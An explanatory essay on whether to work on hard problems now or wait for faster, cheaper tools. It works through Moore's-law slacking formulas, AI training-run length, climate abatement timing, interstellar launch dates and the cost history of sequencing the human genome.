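# When to work on hard problems now and when to wait for stronger tools

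## What is the choice between working now and waiting for a better tool?

Suppose a calculation would take ten years on the best computer a research group can afford today, and next year the same money will buy a computer that does it in five. By waiting a year to buy, the group would get its answer in six years instead of ten. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, gives a simple formula for which calculations benefit from waiting.

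The example assumes that the group can pay for only one computer. With money for two, it could start at once, do a tenth of the work in the first year, move the rest to the new machine and finish after five and a half years, six months sooner than if it had waited. Whether that justifies the price of a second computer depends on how much the group values finishing six months earlier.

People in many fields must choose between working on a problem now, which takes a lot of time or money, and waiting for a better tool that would let them solve it with much less. A tool here is anything that does the work or speeds it up, such as an instrument, a computer, an algorithm or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Biologists faced this choice when reading DNA was slow and expensive. Codebreakers face it whenever a message is too hard for the machines they have. Mathematicians now face it because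 AI systems can prove theorems, and AI safety researchers face it too.

### What an early answer is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains the value of an early start in "Crunch time", the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines more intelligent than people. He treats a discovery as an act that makes information arrive earlier. The discovery is therefore worth only "the value of having the information available earlier than it otherwise would have been", which is less than the value of the information itself.

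Bostrom illustrates this with a colleague's jibe that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't. If somebody else would have proved the same theorem five years later, the medallist's contribution was to make it available five years sooner. Bostrom allows that even a slightly earlier solution has immense value in some cases, most plausibly when people use it at once. He also allows that an earlier theorem can be valuable as a foundation for more theory, but only if that further work is itself important and urgent.

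Suppose the world loses *c* for each year it lacks an answer, and the answer would arrive in year *T* without the early work and in year *S* with it. The early work is then worth *c* × (*T* − *S*), minus what it cost. For example, if a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a cure would come in 2040 anyway, a project that delivers the cure in 2037 saves 30,000 lives. Lives saved from 2040 onwards don't count towards the project's value, because the cure would have saved those people anyway.

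*T* is hard to estimate because nobody observes the date on which an answer would otherwise have come. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes a related problem, replaceability, in *Superintelligence 29*. When one person solves a mathematical question early, whoever would have solved it later does something else, which a third person might have done, and so on. The full effect of the early solution includes all these changes, and it is hard to trace.

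Bostrom advised leaving some of the eternal questions of philosophy and mathematics to more competent successors. Grace's summary gives two reasons for this. An early answer matters little, and the people or machines of the future will probably be better equipped to find it. The advice works best if talent moves easily between problems. A gifted topologist who gives up topology may turn out to be a mediocre epidemiologist, and then the world has delayed a theorem and gained little in exchange. This doesn't undermine Bostrom's account of a discovery's value, but it does mean that less is lost when someone spends a career on a question that could have waited, because they had fewer good alternatives than the jibe about the medal implies.

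### Direct work, enabling work and the doubling time

"Working now" can mean two different activities. Direct work is work on the problem itself with current tools, such as running the ten-year calculation on today's computer. Enabling work makes a later tool possible, better or easier to use on the problem. Examples are designing the faster chip, collecting the data the calculation will need, and settling on a definition precise enough for a program to use. A group that puts off its direct work can still do enabling work.

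The doubling time is how long a tool takes to become twice as fast, or half as expensive, for the same job. Gottbrath and colleagues used a doubling time of eighteen months for computers, following Moore's law, the observation that the computing power a given sum buys grows exponentially. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000,000 today costs $500,000 in eighteen months, $250,000 in three years and roughly $10,000 in ten years.

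A doubling time should be measured for the same job, because a new machine may double the speed of one program and barely help another. It also describes past improvement, which may not continue. In *Simulations* (2012), Daan Frenkel, a physicist who simulates molecules, used the same eighteen-month doubling time to discuss when scientists should refrain from computing. He also warned that Moore's law is "not a law but an extrapolation" and will fail at some point. Anyone who plans to wait ten years is assuming that it will hold for at least the first five.

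### How tools improve

In the simplest kind of improvement, the same job gets cheaper. The steps are known and only their price changes, so a planner who trusts the doubling time can estimate when the job will be affordable.

A new instrument can also make a new kind of observation possible. Before the telescope, no one could have seen the moons of Jupiter, however patiently they looked. A steady fall in price sometimes has this effect too. In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), the computer scientist Butler Lampson describes how something becomes feasible, first technically and then economically, when an exponential curve crosses a boundary. His examples are spreadsheets in the late 1970s, email in the 1980s and machine learning around 2012. Until the curve crosses that boundary, the falling price may look irrelevant to the people who will later depend on it.

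Finally, a new solver, such as a person with a better theory or an AI system that finds a proof, can supply the ideas. Planning is harder here than with a slow computer, because nobody can say how many steps remain in an argument nobody has thought of. The ten-year calculation is one-tenth done after a year, but a mathematician who has worked for a year on an unsolved problem may be nearly finished or may have spent the year on an approach that cannot succeed, and often can't tell which.

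The choice also depends on why the tool improves. Some tools get better regardless of what the people with the problem do. For example, an astronomer who buys no computer this year does not slow the chip industry down. Other tools get better because people work on the problem, so waiting delays the improvement they are waiting for.

Technology researchers have a formula for each case. In the cost version of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, as *C* = *a*·e^(−*mt*), where *t* is time and *a* and *m* are constants. In Wright's law, cost depends on *Q*, the total amount ever produced, as *C* = *b*·*Q*^(−*w*), where *b* and *w* are constants. The two laws are usually hard to tell apart. If production grows exponentially, so that *Q* = e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes *C* = *b*·e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*, and both fit the same price record. *Limits to green growth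 and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that, in a comparison across 62 products, both laws did better than several alternatives, with Wright's only marginally ahead of Moore's.

The two laws have opposite implications for waiting. If costs fall with time, everyone can wait and the price will still fall. If they fall with production and everyone waits, *Q* stops growing and the price stays where it is. *The dynamics of technology diffusion and the impacts of climate policy instruments* (2013) models electricity supply in the second way, with costs that fall only as cumulative investment grows. Even then, a small buyer can wait while others pay for the learning, but a government that is a tool's only customer cannot.

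Climate economists have developed this point furthest, because they must decide when to cut emissions while the technology is still improving. In *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, Goulder and Mathai found that it makes sense to delay some emission cuts if the technology improves through research and development, but their analysis gives no general answer if it improves through the experience of making cuts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explains why in *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*. Learning makes future cuts cheaper, which favours delay, but each cut made today has added value because it produces some of that learning.

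In the research case, people postpone the direct work, which is cutting emissions. Somebody still has to do the enabling work first, which is the research that makes later cuts cheap, so the case does not justify doing nothing.

### Five facts that settle the choice

Whether to start or to wait depends on five facts about the case.

1. The speed of improvement. A tool with a doubling time of one year rewards patience far more than a tool with a doubling time of twenty, provided the pace lasts and applies to the job in hand.

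2. The cost of delay. Frenkel mentions the yearly contest for the largest known prime number and the similar contest for the largest simulation, records that soon fall and usually have limited scientific impact. The world loses very little if such a record comes two years late. A vaccine in an epidemic is at the other extreme.

3. Any deadline, meaning a date after which the answer is worth little or nothing. A cost of delay mounts up year by year, while a deadline takes everything at once: a forecast of Tuesday's storm is useless on Wednesday. A near deadline can rule out waiting even for a tool that improves very quickly.

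4. Whether early work feeds the tool. If it does, part of the return on today's expensive effort is a cheaper effort tomorrow, and a comparison of today's price with tomorrow's leaves that part out.

5. Whether people can undo early work. A group that regrets a slow calculation can throw it away and lose only what it spent. A dam in the wrong valley is much harder to take back, and so is a poor technical standard that an entire industry has adopted. Waiting can be irreversible as well, for instance when a species dies out before anyone has collected a specimen.

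These facts can favor different choices. Rapid improvement in the tool is a reason to wait, but serious harm from delay is a reason to start now. No single fact settles the choice unless a deadline falls before the better tool arrives.

### AI as the better tool

In mathematics and in AI safety the tool in question is an AI system, and some terms from that field need explaining.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight. For example, it may create files, act on the web or delegate tasks to other agents (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The term has no settled definition, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also includes learning and coherence over time in its criteria.

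A benchmark is a standardised test, usually a fixed set of tasks with a score, that lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and over time. Benchmarks are the closest thing we have to a direct measure of how fast AI is improving, but they are imperfect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they do reliably.

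A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language so that a computer can verify every step. The most widely used of these languages is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. A small trusted program called the kernel checks each Lean proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026) point out in their lecture notes *Lean* that this design suits AI-assisted mathematics, because the proof can come from an untrusted source.

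Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Lean's developers stress this limit in *Validating a Lean Proof*. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it after the Riemann hypothesis and prove it, even though it is a different statement. A person who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on.

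Lean also offers a clear example of enabling work. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), 57 early-career mathematicians met in New York for two weeks in June 2025 and, among other exercises, completed a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the theorem was true, so the gain was the definitions and smaller results that the participants added to Lean's library. Later users can build on these, so the tool becomes faster as more people use it.

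AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The more capable a misaligned system is, the more harm it can do. More capable AI might also make alignment research much easier, which is the usual argument for waiting. But the same advances that produce this better tool also bring the danger closer, leaving less time to finish the work. Researchers disagree about how much of it can wait for AI that helps with it.

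## When does waiting for a faster tool finish the job sooner or cheaper?

Gottbrath and colleagues worked out when a group with money for one computer should buy it to get its answer as early as possible. They measured a job by *N*, the number of months it would take on the best machine the group can afford today, and used the 18-month doubling time.

### Buying one machine

If the group waits *s* months, it gets a machine 2^(*s*/18) times as fast as today's. The run then takes *N*·2^(−*s*/18) months, and the group has its answer after a total of

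*s* + *N*·2^(−*s*/18) months.

Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the run by a fraction ln 2/18, or just under 4%, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Waiting a month therefore saves almost five months on a ten-year run, which finishes sooner, but only about two weeks on a one-year run, which finishes later. The gain and the loss balance when the run takes 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. For any tool that improves exponentially, this critical run time, *t*c, equals the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times.

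A job that takes less than 26 months on today's machine should therefore start at once. With a longer job, the group should wait until a new machine could do it in 26 months, and then buy. Setting *N*·2^(−*s*/18) equal to *t*c and solving for *s* gives the best wait:

*s* = *t*c·ln(*N*/*t*c).

Adding the 26-month run gives the total time, *t*c·(1 + ln(*N*/*t*c)).

Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a group that wants to take a year off. It should choose a job that would take 41.2 months on today's machine. If it waits 12 months and then runs the job for about 26 months on a faster machine, it finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started straight away.

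Longer jobs gain much more. For a job of 120 months, the ten years of the earlier example, the results are as follows.

| Wait before buying (months) | Speed compared with today | Length of run (months) | Answer arrives after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 56 | 76 |
| 40 | 4.7 | 26 | 66 |
| 60 | 10 | 12 | 72 |
| 80 | 22 | 6 | 86 |
| 119 | 98 | 1 | 120 |

The group finishes soonest, at about 66 months, if it waits about 40 months before buying a machine. Buying ten months earlier or later than that delays the finish by only about two months. If the group waited 119 months to buy, it would still finish at about the same time as a rival that had been computing for the whole ten years.

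The total time, including the wait, grows with the logarithm of *N*, so a job ten times as long takes only 60 months more. A calculation that would take a century on today's machine could be finished in ten and a half years if computers kept improving on schedule. But if progress stopped on the day the group began its 40-month wait, the 120-month job would take 160 months.

In *Simulations*, Frenkel frames the same calculation as a race between two research groups, one that buys a computer now and one that waits. The group that buys now wins if the job takes less than 2.17 years. Otherwise, the group that waits can beat it. He stresses that this limit applies to elapsed time, not processor years. A job that needs a hundred processor years takes one year on a hundred processors, so a group that already has the processors should start it today.

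Astronomers took the formula into account when they considered real purchases. *Computational Asteroseismology* discusses a parallel computer built to study the vibrations of stars. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since it was finished. For the next machine, the paper recommends estimating a budget in both time and dollars, and it considers the extra cost of parts that would make later upgrades easy.

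### Upgrading along the way

Upgrades change the answer completely. Suppose the group can replace its machine whenever a better one appears, at no cost, and carry over the work already done. After *t* months its machine runs e^(*t*/*t*c) times as fast as today's. Adding up the work over *T* months gives *t*c·(e^(*T*/*t*c) − 1), and the job is finished when this equals *N*. The total time is then

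*T* = *t*c·ln(1 + *N*/*t*c).

For the 120-month job this comes to about 45 months, 21 fewer than the best the group could do by waiting. Starting at once is then the fastest plan, because the group loses nothing by using the machine it has. With only one free replacement, the group could compute on today's machine for 37 months, switch to a new one, and finish after 57 months in total, still sooner than if it had waited.

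However, the group completes only 13% of the job in the first year of continuous upgrades, and doing no work that year would delay the finish by less than three months.

Waiting helps when early work uses up something that later work needs. A group that spends its money on today's computer can't spend it on a better one later, which is the only reason for the 40-month wait. Likewise, an archaeologist who grinds up part of a unique bone to test it leaves less for a future laboratory with a more sensitive method. If early work uses up nothing that later work needs, the prospect of a faster tool is no reason to delay it.

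Labour is a less obvious case because a group can't save this year's working hours for next year, as it can with money. If it waits, it can only use those hours on something else, so starting early means giving up whatever else they would have achieved.

### Training runs for AI models

AI developers face a version of this choice whenever they train a large model, because a training run, the computation that produces the model, can occupy thousands of expensive chips for months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) assumes a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much computing as possible by a fixed deadline. Starting later gives the developer better chips but a shorter run. If the computing that a dollar buys grows at rate *g*, a run that starts at *S* and ends at *T* delivers an amount proportional to e^(*gS*)·(*T* − *S*). This is largest when the run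 lasts 1/*g*, which is again the critical run time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the price-performance of chips doubled every 2.46 years, so no training run should last longer than about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to start later, and including them cut the limit to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated its estimates of yearly progress to a factor of 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware, which together double what a dollar buys every six months. This lowers the limit to 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14 months.

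Sevilla and colleagues also considered developers who replace their chips in the middle of a run. They found that a developer on a fixed budget gains nothing from this option, because it does best to spend everything at the moment when a dollar buys the most computing before the deadline. If new money keeps coming in, the developer can start with what it has and add chips as it goes, so a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait.

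*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the theory with 95 past runs and found that developers mostly don't plan this way. The average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date and delivered about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. New chips came out only every one or two years, so a short delay usually brought no better hardware. Developers could also keep using their chips after the run ended, which made a late purchase less wasteful than the theory assumes.

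The longest run in the data took six months, which exceeded the tightest theoretical limit of 5.4 months but none of the others. The arithmetic is therefore useful as a rough ceiling, though it doesn't describe well how anyone decides. In reply to the test, a member of Epoch wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Gottbrath's formula leaves out these losses because it includes only the date of the answer.

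### Waiting for a lower price

Many jobs, such as sequencing a genome, are limited more by money than by time. The same is true of computing on rented machines, because a group can shorten the run by renting more of them. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents has a strong incentive to wait until just before the deadline and then use a very large number of chips briefly. Without a deadline, the group's only reason not to wait forever is what it loses by not having the answer.

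Suppose the answer is worth *b* a year from the day it arrives, and its cost *C* falls at a steady rate *g*, so that *C* = *C*₀·e^(−*gt*) after *t* years, where *C*₀ is the cost today. The discount rate *r* is the yearly return the group's money would earn elsewhere. For simplicity, suppose also that the work takes no time once the group has paid for it.

While the group waits, it loses *b* a year. It gains *gC* a year because the price is falling, and *rC* because its money is still earning a return. It should go on waiting as long as (*g* + *r*)·*C* is greater than *b*, and start when the cost has fallen to

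*C* = *b*/(*g* + *r*).

Calculus gives the same answer. The value today of starting in year *t* is (*b*/*r*)·e^(−*rt*) − *C*₀·e^(−(*g*+*r*)*t*), and its derivative with respect to *t* is zero at this cost.

Suppose an answer is worth $100 million a year, the discount rate is 0.05 a year, and the cost starts at $3 billion and falls at a rate of 0.5 a year. The cost then halves about every 17 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. The group should start when the cost reaches $100 million/0.55, or about $182 million, after about 5.6 years.

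The project would have passed an ordinary cost–benefit test much earlier, when waiting was still the better choice. At a discount rate of 0.05, $100 million a year for ever is worth $2 billion, and the cost falls below $2 billion within ten months. But a group that buys at that point pays $2 billion for something worth $2 billion, so it gains nothing. If it waits five years for the threshold, its gain is worth about $1.4 billion in today's money.

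A high cost of delay favors starting sooner. If the answer were worth $1 billion a year, the group should start after one year, at a cost of $1.8 billion. If it were worth more than $1.65 billion a year, the group should start today and pay the full $3 billion. People will often disagree about *b*, especially when it includes lives or lost knowledge, but doubling *b* makes the best starting date earlier by only the time the cost takes to halve, which here is 17 months.

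Suppose the answer becomes worthless on a fixed date. The threshold stays the same, because a year of waiting still costs *b*, but the project may no longer be worth doing. With a deadline in seven years, the group would pay $182 million after 5.6 years and then have less than a year and a half to use the answer, a benefit worth less than $140 million. Every other starting date also leads to a loss. The group would have to give up the project or find a way to bring the cost down sooner.

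### When to launch a starship

Travel to the stars is an extreme case because the journey takes centuries. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap" in which travellers who expect a faster ship to overtake them have a reason not to leave. As long as ships keep improving, a civilisation might put off the voyage indefinitely.

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight that quotes the paper at length, he starts with a ship that travels at 150 kilometres a second and would take 12,000 years to get there. He then supposes that the achievable speed doubles every hundred years. This makes the critical run time 100/ln 2, or 144 years, and Gottbrath's formula gives a wait of 638 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's own figures as a departure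 in about 635 years and a journey of 145 years.

He states the growth rate as 1.4% a year, which looks inconsistent, since speed growing at that rate would double in only 50 years. He probably meant growth in energy, which has to quadruple for speed to double. At 1.4% a year, that takes a century.

Kennedy called this the wait calculation. Anyone who leaves before or after the best date will arrive later than the people who leave on it, so from that date on, the prospect of a faster ship is no longer a reason to wait. He also thought it irrational to hold out for a breakthrough, because an advance in one field seldom changes the overall rate of growth, and if growth slowed, leaving earlier might turn out to have been better.

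All of this depends on more than six centuries of steady growth. Kennedy defended that assumption with history, arguing, for instance, that the Black Death held Europe back only temporarily, and that about 150 years later its ships were crossing the oceans and its banks were financing new trade. Paul Gilster, a medievalist by training, reports the argument in Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) and found this optimism "hard to swallow".

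The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared a steam locomotive of 1804, which he put at about one metre a second, with the space probe Voyager 1, at 17 kilometres a second, and estimated that top speed had doubled every 15 years. With that figure in place of Kennedy's hundred years, travellers could reach Barnard's Star about 160 years from now instead of 780. Heller warns that small changes in such growth rates dramatically change the predictions, and the trend from locomotives to space probes is weak evidence about starships.

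His more solid contribution is to show that the case for waiting weakens as ships approach the speed of light, because they can't exceed it and so their speeds can't keep doubling. For Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, he calculated that further waiting becomes pointless once a probe can travel at about 20% of the speed of light. The trip would then take about 22 years, which is the critical run time for a doubling time of 15 years. The same reasoning applies to any tool near a physical limit, because a planner who assumes the old growth rate will continue past that limit will wait too long.

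A reader of Centauri Dreams raised a different objection. In 1982 this reader had run a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could now repeat it in under two hours. Even so, the reader had learned something in 1982 by writing and testing the program, and the faster machines existed only because other buyers had not waited.

### When the work itself improves the tool

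Goulder and Mathai's 2000 paper on cutting emissions addresses this objection mathematically. In their model, a planner chooses how far to cut emissions each year to keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below a target concentration at the lowest total cost. Knowledge makes cuts cheaper. It grows with research spending in one version of the model and with the cuts themselves (learning by doing) in the other.

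Unlike the group with one computer, the planner can do part of the job now and part later. Each further tonne cut in a given year costs more than the one before, so it makes no sense to leave all the cuts to one year, however cheap that year is. The better tool only changes how much the planner should do now.

In *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, Schwoon and Tol explain why research that makes later emissions cuts cheaper reduces the cuts made now. In the research version, the planner cuts emissions this year until the last tonne cut costs τ, the value today of avoiding one more tonne. If research will make later cuts cheaper, a tonne emitted today matters less because the planner can make up for it cheaply later. This lowers τ, so the planner cuts less this year.

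With learning by doing, the last tonne cut this year also produces knowledge. If that knowledge is worth λ, the planner makes cuts until the last tonne costs τ + λ. Cheaper cuts in the future still lower τ, but λ is added to it, so in theory learning by doing can either raise or lower the number of tonnes cut this year.

Goulder (2004), in *Induced technological change and climate policy*, reports that with a fixed concentration target, research shifted emissions cuts into the future by an "almost imperceptible" amount. Learning by doing had a larger effect. It increased early cuts in almost all of Goulder and Mathai's simulations, often substantially. The exception was a very strict target, which already required such large early cuts that a little more practice taught the planner very little.

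Emissions cuts grew over time in the simulations Goulder reviewed, so most of the work came later, but every study also called for some cuts immediately. In his own work with Mathai, the first year's cut was about 0.8% of world emissions when the planner had to meet a fixed target, and about 0.5% when the planner weighed the costs of cuts against their benefits. Goulder considered these amounts far from trivial.

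Schwoon and Tol thought the model made waiting look too easy, because it let the planner move from small cuts to large ones at any speed for no extra cost. In real economies, rapid change means scrapping equipment that still works, since cars and refrigerators last ten years or more, and power stations and grids last 30 to 50. When they added a charge for rapid change, the best plan made larger cuts at the start. The effect of research on those early cuts shrank by half, and the effect of learning by doing almost disappeared or changed sign. They admit that their model somewhat overstates the first year's cuts, because the planner can choose the starting level without paying this charge.

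Their correction matters beyond climate policy, because waiting saves less time when a better tool speeds up only part of the work. In Gottbrath's problem, the machine's speed is the only limit, so a group that waits 119 months can then do ten years of computing in five weeks. A country that waits for the perfect power station still has to build hundreds of them, train people to run them and connect them to the grid.

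## Did it pay to start sequencing the human genome before sequencing was cheap?

The human genome is about 3 billion chemical letters of DNA, each an A, C, G or T. Sequencing means finding their order. In 1987 a skilled laboratory worker could sequence 50,000 to 100,000 letters a year, at $1 to $2 a letter. The longest unbroken stretch of human DNA anyone had sequenced was 150,000 letters, or 0.005% of the genome.

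These figures come from the US National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), in which a committee of biologists advised the government on whether to sequence the rest. The committee calculated that the job would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion, even at the faster rate. It also wanted to sequence the genomes of other species, which would double the cost, because comparing genomes shows which human sequences matter.

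### The plan of 1988

Many biologists opposed the idea. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated in the mid-1980s that the work would take 100 years, which was about right for the technology of 1985. He and the geneticist David Botstein, who had warned against "mindless big science", soon changed their minds, but others remained opposed. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, urged colleagues across the country to protest, and in July 1990 testified against the project in the Senate. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued at the same hearing that individual researchers would sequence the genome anyway, working as they always had.

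The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg objected that very little of the genome codes for proteins. The National Research Council's committee had already considered this point. It put the coding part at 5% or less and agreed that, with the methods of 1987, it was cheaper to pick out and sequence only that part. But it expected sequencing to become so cheap that picking out the coding part would cost more than sequencing everything. It also expected the rest of the genome to contain important sequences that nobody had suspected, such as switches that turn genes on and off.

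The committee recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, beginning with maps and better tools. It rejected starting to sequence at once in one or a few large centres because current methods were too slow and expensive. It also rejected making no special effort, because the full sequence would then take more than 20 years to complete, if it was ever completed.

A map shows where landmarks lie along each chromosome, one of the long DNA molecules that make up the genome. The committee wanted mapping to begin immediately because the methods were nearly good enough and a shared map would soon spare laboratories from hunting for genes separately, one at a time. Meanwhile, engineers and biologists would try to improve sequencing in steps of five- to tenfold. Pilot projects would each sequence about a million letters of DNA to find out what went wrong at a larger scale. No one would sequence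 the whole genome until the tools were ready.

The plan therefore started the enabling work at once and postponed most of the direct work.

### Thirteen years and a rival

The Human Genome Project began in 1990, with a budget of $3 billion and a target date of 2005. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who led three of the agencies that funded it, describe its progress in *The Human Genome Project* (2003). Researchers finished two kinds of map, one in 1994 and the other in 1998. By February 1999, with more than half the time gone, they had sequenced less than 15% of the genome.

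That month the project's leaders decided to produce a working draft by the spring of 2000, 18 months earlier than planned. Past attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and this plan required a tenfold increase within months. The new machines performed poorly at first, but by January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 letters a second, about as many as the best laboratories of the mid-1980s had sequenced in a day. They released the draft in June 2000 and the finished sequence in April 2003, more than two years ahead of schedule.

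The project had aimed to spend 25 cents per finished letter, and by November 2002 the cost was below 9 cents. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing the sequence cost another $150 million. The United States spent about $2.7 billion on the whole project, which also paid for maps, new technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics.

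The public project hurried partly because Celera Genomics, a company founded in May 1998, had also set out to sequence the human genome. Celera used a "shotgun" method, which breaks the whole genome into pieces and uses computers to reassemble them, without first building the detailed maps that the public project used. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, the two efforts together produced more data, sooner, than either would have alone.

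Collins and colleagues give Celera a smaller role in speeding up the public project. Some of the project's scientists had been calling for a faster pace since the mid-1990s, and the necessary automation was in place by 1999. But once Celera was competing, waiting for cheaper machines might have meant losing free access to the genome. The public centres had agreed in 1996 to release their data within 24 hours, while scientists feared that Celera might offer the genome only to paying subscribers.

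### Two ways to read DNA

The project used a method that Frederick Sanger and his colleagues published in 1977. It works as follows.

1. Take many identical pieces of DNA and add an enzyme that copies them, along with a supply of the four letters.
2. Mix in a little of an altered A that stops the copying wherever the enzyme happens to use it. This produces partial copies of many lengths, each ending at an A.
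3. Do the same with altered versions of C, G and T.
4. Draw the copies through a gel with an electric field. Short copies move faster, so the gel sorts them by length. The last letter of each copy, taken from the shortest to the longest, spells out the sequence.

In 1987, trained workers read the results by eye from X-ray film. By 1999, each altered letter had its own coloured dye, and a laser detected the colours as the copies moved through a thin tube. But each piece of DNA still had to be prepared and run through a tube separately, and each run yielded only 500 or 600 letters.

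The newer methods read millions of pieces at once. The most widely used one, now sold by the company Illumina, has these steps.

1. Break the DNA into short fragments, fix them to a glass surface and copy each one on the spot, so that it forms a tiny cluster.
2. Wash the surface with the four letters. Each has a coloured dye and a chemical cap that stops the copying after a single letter.
3. Photograph the surface. The colour of each cluster reveals the next letter of that fragment.
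4. Remove the dyes and caps and repeat, usually 75 to 150 times.

Each round of washing and photographing reads one more letter of every fragment on the surface. Engineers could cut the cost per letter by packing more clusters onto that surface, with almost no extra handling. With Sanger's method, twice as many fragments meant nearly twice as much work.

The effect on cost was enormous. The table gives some of the NHGRI data on the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome, from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

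| Date | Cost per genome | Method |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | Sanger |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | Sanger |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million | Parallel |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | Parallel |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | Parallel |
| October 2015 | $1,200 | Parallel |
| May 2022 | $560 | Parallel |

From 2001 to 2007 the cost of sequencing a genome halved about every 19 or 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Over the next four years it halved about every five months. A planner who extended the old trend from October 2007 would have expected a genome to cost $1.3 million in October 2011, about 170 times the true figure. From then until 2022 the cost halved only about every 33 months. The halving time was a good guide to future costs while the sequencing method stayed the same, but planners could not have used it to predict the switch to a new method.

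These figures are estimates, because the centres mostly sequenced other species until 2009. NHGRI calculated the cost of a human genome from the cost per million letters, and left out most of the cost of later analysis. Because the new methods produce shorter fragments, it assumed that machines would read each letter 30 times on average, instead of six.

Companies now advertise lower prices. Illumina (2025) quotes about $200 per genome, and in October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced machines that bring the price down to $60. Companies don't always disclose what their prices include, so these figures are not directly comparable with NHGRI's costs.

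### What a later start would have saved

A better machine could have reduced the $450 million spent on the draft and the finished sequence. It would also have made the other species' genomes cheaper to sequence, but the following estimate leaves out those savings.

If the cost was already falling in 1999 at the later rate of about 0.43 a year, and the discount rate was 0.05, starting large-scale sequencing in 2000 instead of 1999 would have saved about $170 million, including a year's interest, and delayed the sequence by a year. The threshold for a falling price is then 0.48 (the sum of the two rates) times the $450 million cost, or about $215 million a year. If the sequence was worth at least that much, there was no reason to wait past 1999.

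In 1988, $200 million was about 3% of what the US government spent each year on biological research. If that research was worth what it cost, the sequence only had to make it slightly more than 3% more valuable to be worth over $200 million a year, even before counting any benefit to other countries or to patients. James Watson, who first led the genome project at the US National Institutes of Health, thought delay would do much more harm than this estimate implies, and called it "essentially immoral" not to finish as fast as possible.

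Starting in 2008 would have saved nearly all the money, since NHGRI estimates that a finished sequence would have cost only $20 million to $25 million by 2006. But biologists would have spent nine more years without the sequence. The delay would have been a net gain only if the sequence was worth less than about $60 million a year, and even then the best starting date was well before 2008. If the sequence was worth $100 million a year, the best starting date was early 2001. The later savings were small because once the price had fallen to $25 million, better machines could save at most another $25 million.

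The same arithmetic supports the decision not to begin at full scale in 1988. The cost of a finished letter fell from at least $1 in 1987 to 9 cents in 2002, halving roughly every four years. With the full job priced at $3 billion, starting immediately made sense only if the sequence was worth more than $600 million a year, nearly a tenth of the federal budget for biology. The committee's choice looks good in hindsight, though nobody could have known the rate of improvement in advance. The project waited about ten years before sequencing at full scale and spent that time on genome maps and sequencing machines.

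### What the cheap genomes owed to the first one

All these calculations assume that the cost of sequencing would have fallen on the same schedule if nobody had sequenced the human genome. That is doubtful, so the estimate for 2008 is probably too favorable to waiting.

A fragment of 100 letters is of little use until someone knows where it belongs. If a reference genome exists, a computer can find the matching place in it. Without one, the computer has to work out the order from overlaps between fragments. Where the genome contains a repeated stretch longer than a fragment, the computer can't determine which copy the fragment came from.

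Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the "$1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment". Their figures from 2008 onwards assume that a reference genome is available, and the Human Genome Project produced that reference. Nobody could have sequenced the first human genome for $343,000 in October 2008. A project that began then would have needed Sanger's method, at a cost of several million dollars for a draft and more for a finished sequence, or would have had to wait for machines that read longer fragments.

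Public money also helped build the later machines. In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss describes a programme that NHGRI began in 2004, a year after the project ended. Then, a draft of a human-sized genome took 100 machines three to four months and cost about $10 million, according to NHGRI (2010). The programme aimed to cut the cost a hundredfold in five years and a hundredfold again in the next five. The cost reached the first target, $100,000, in 2009 and came close to the second, $1,000, in 2015, about a year late.

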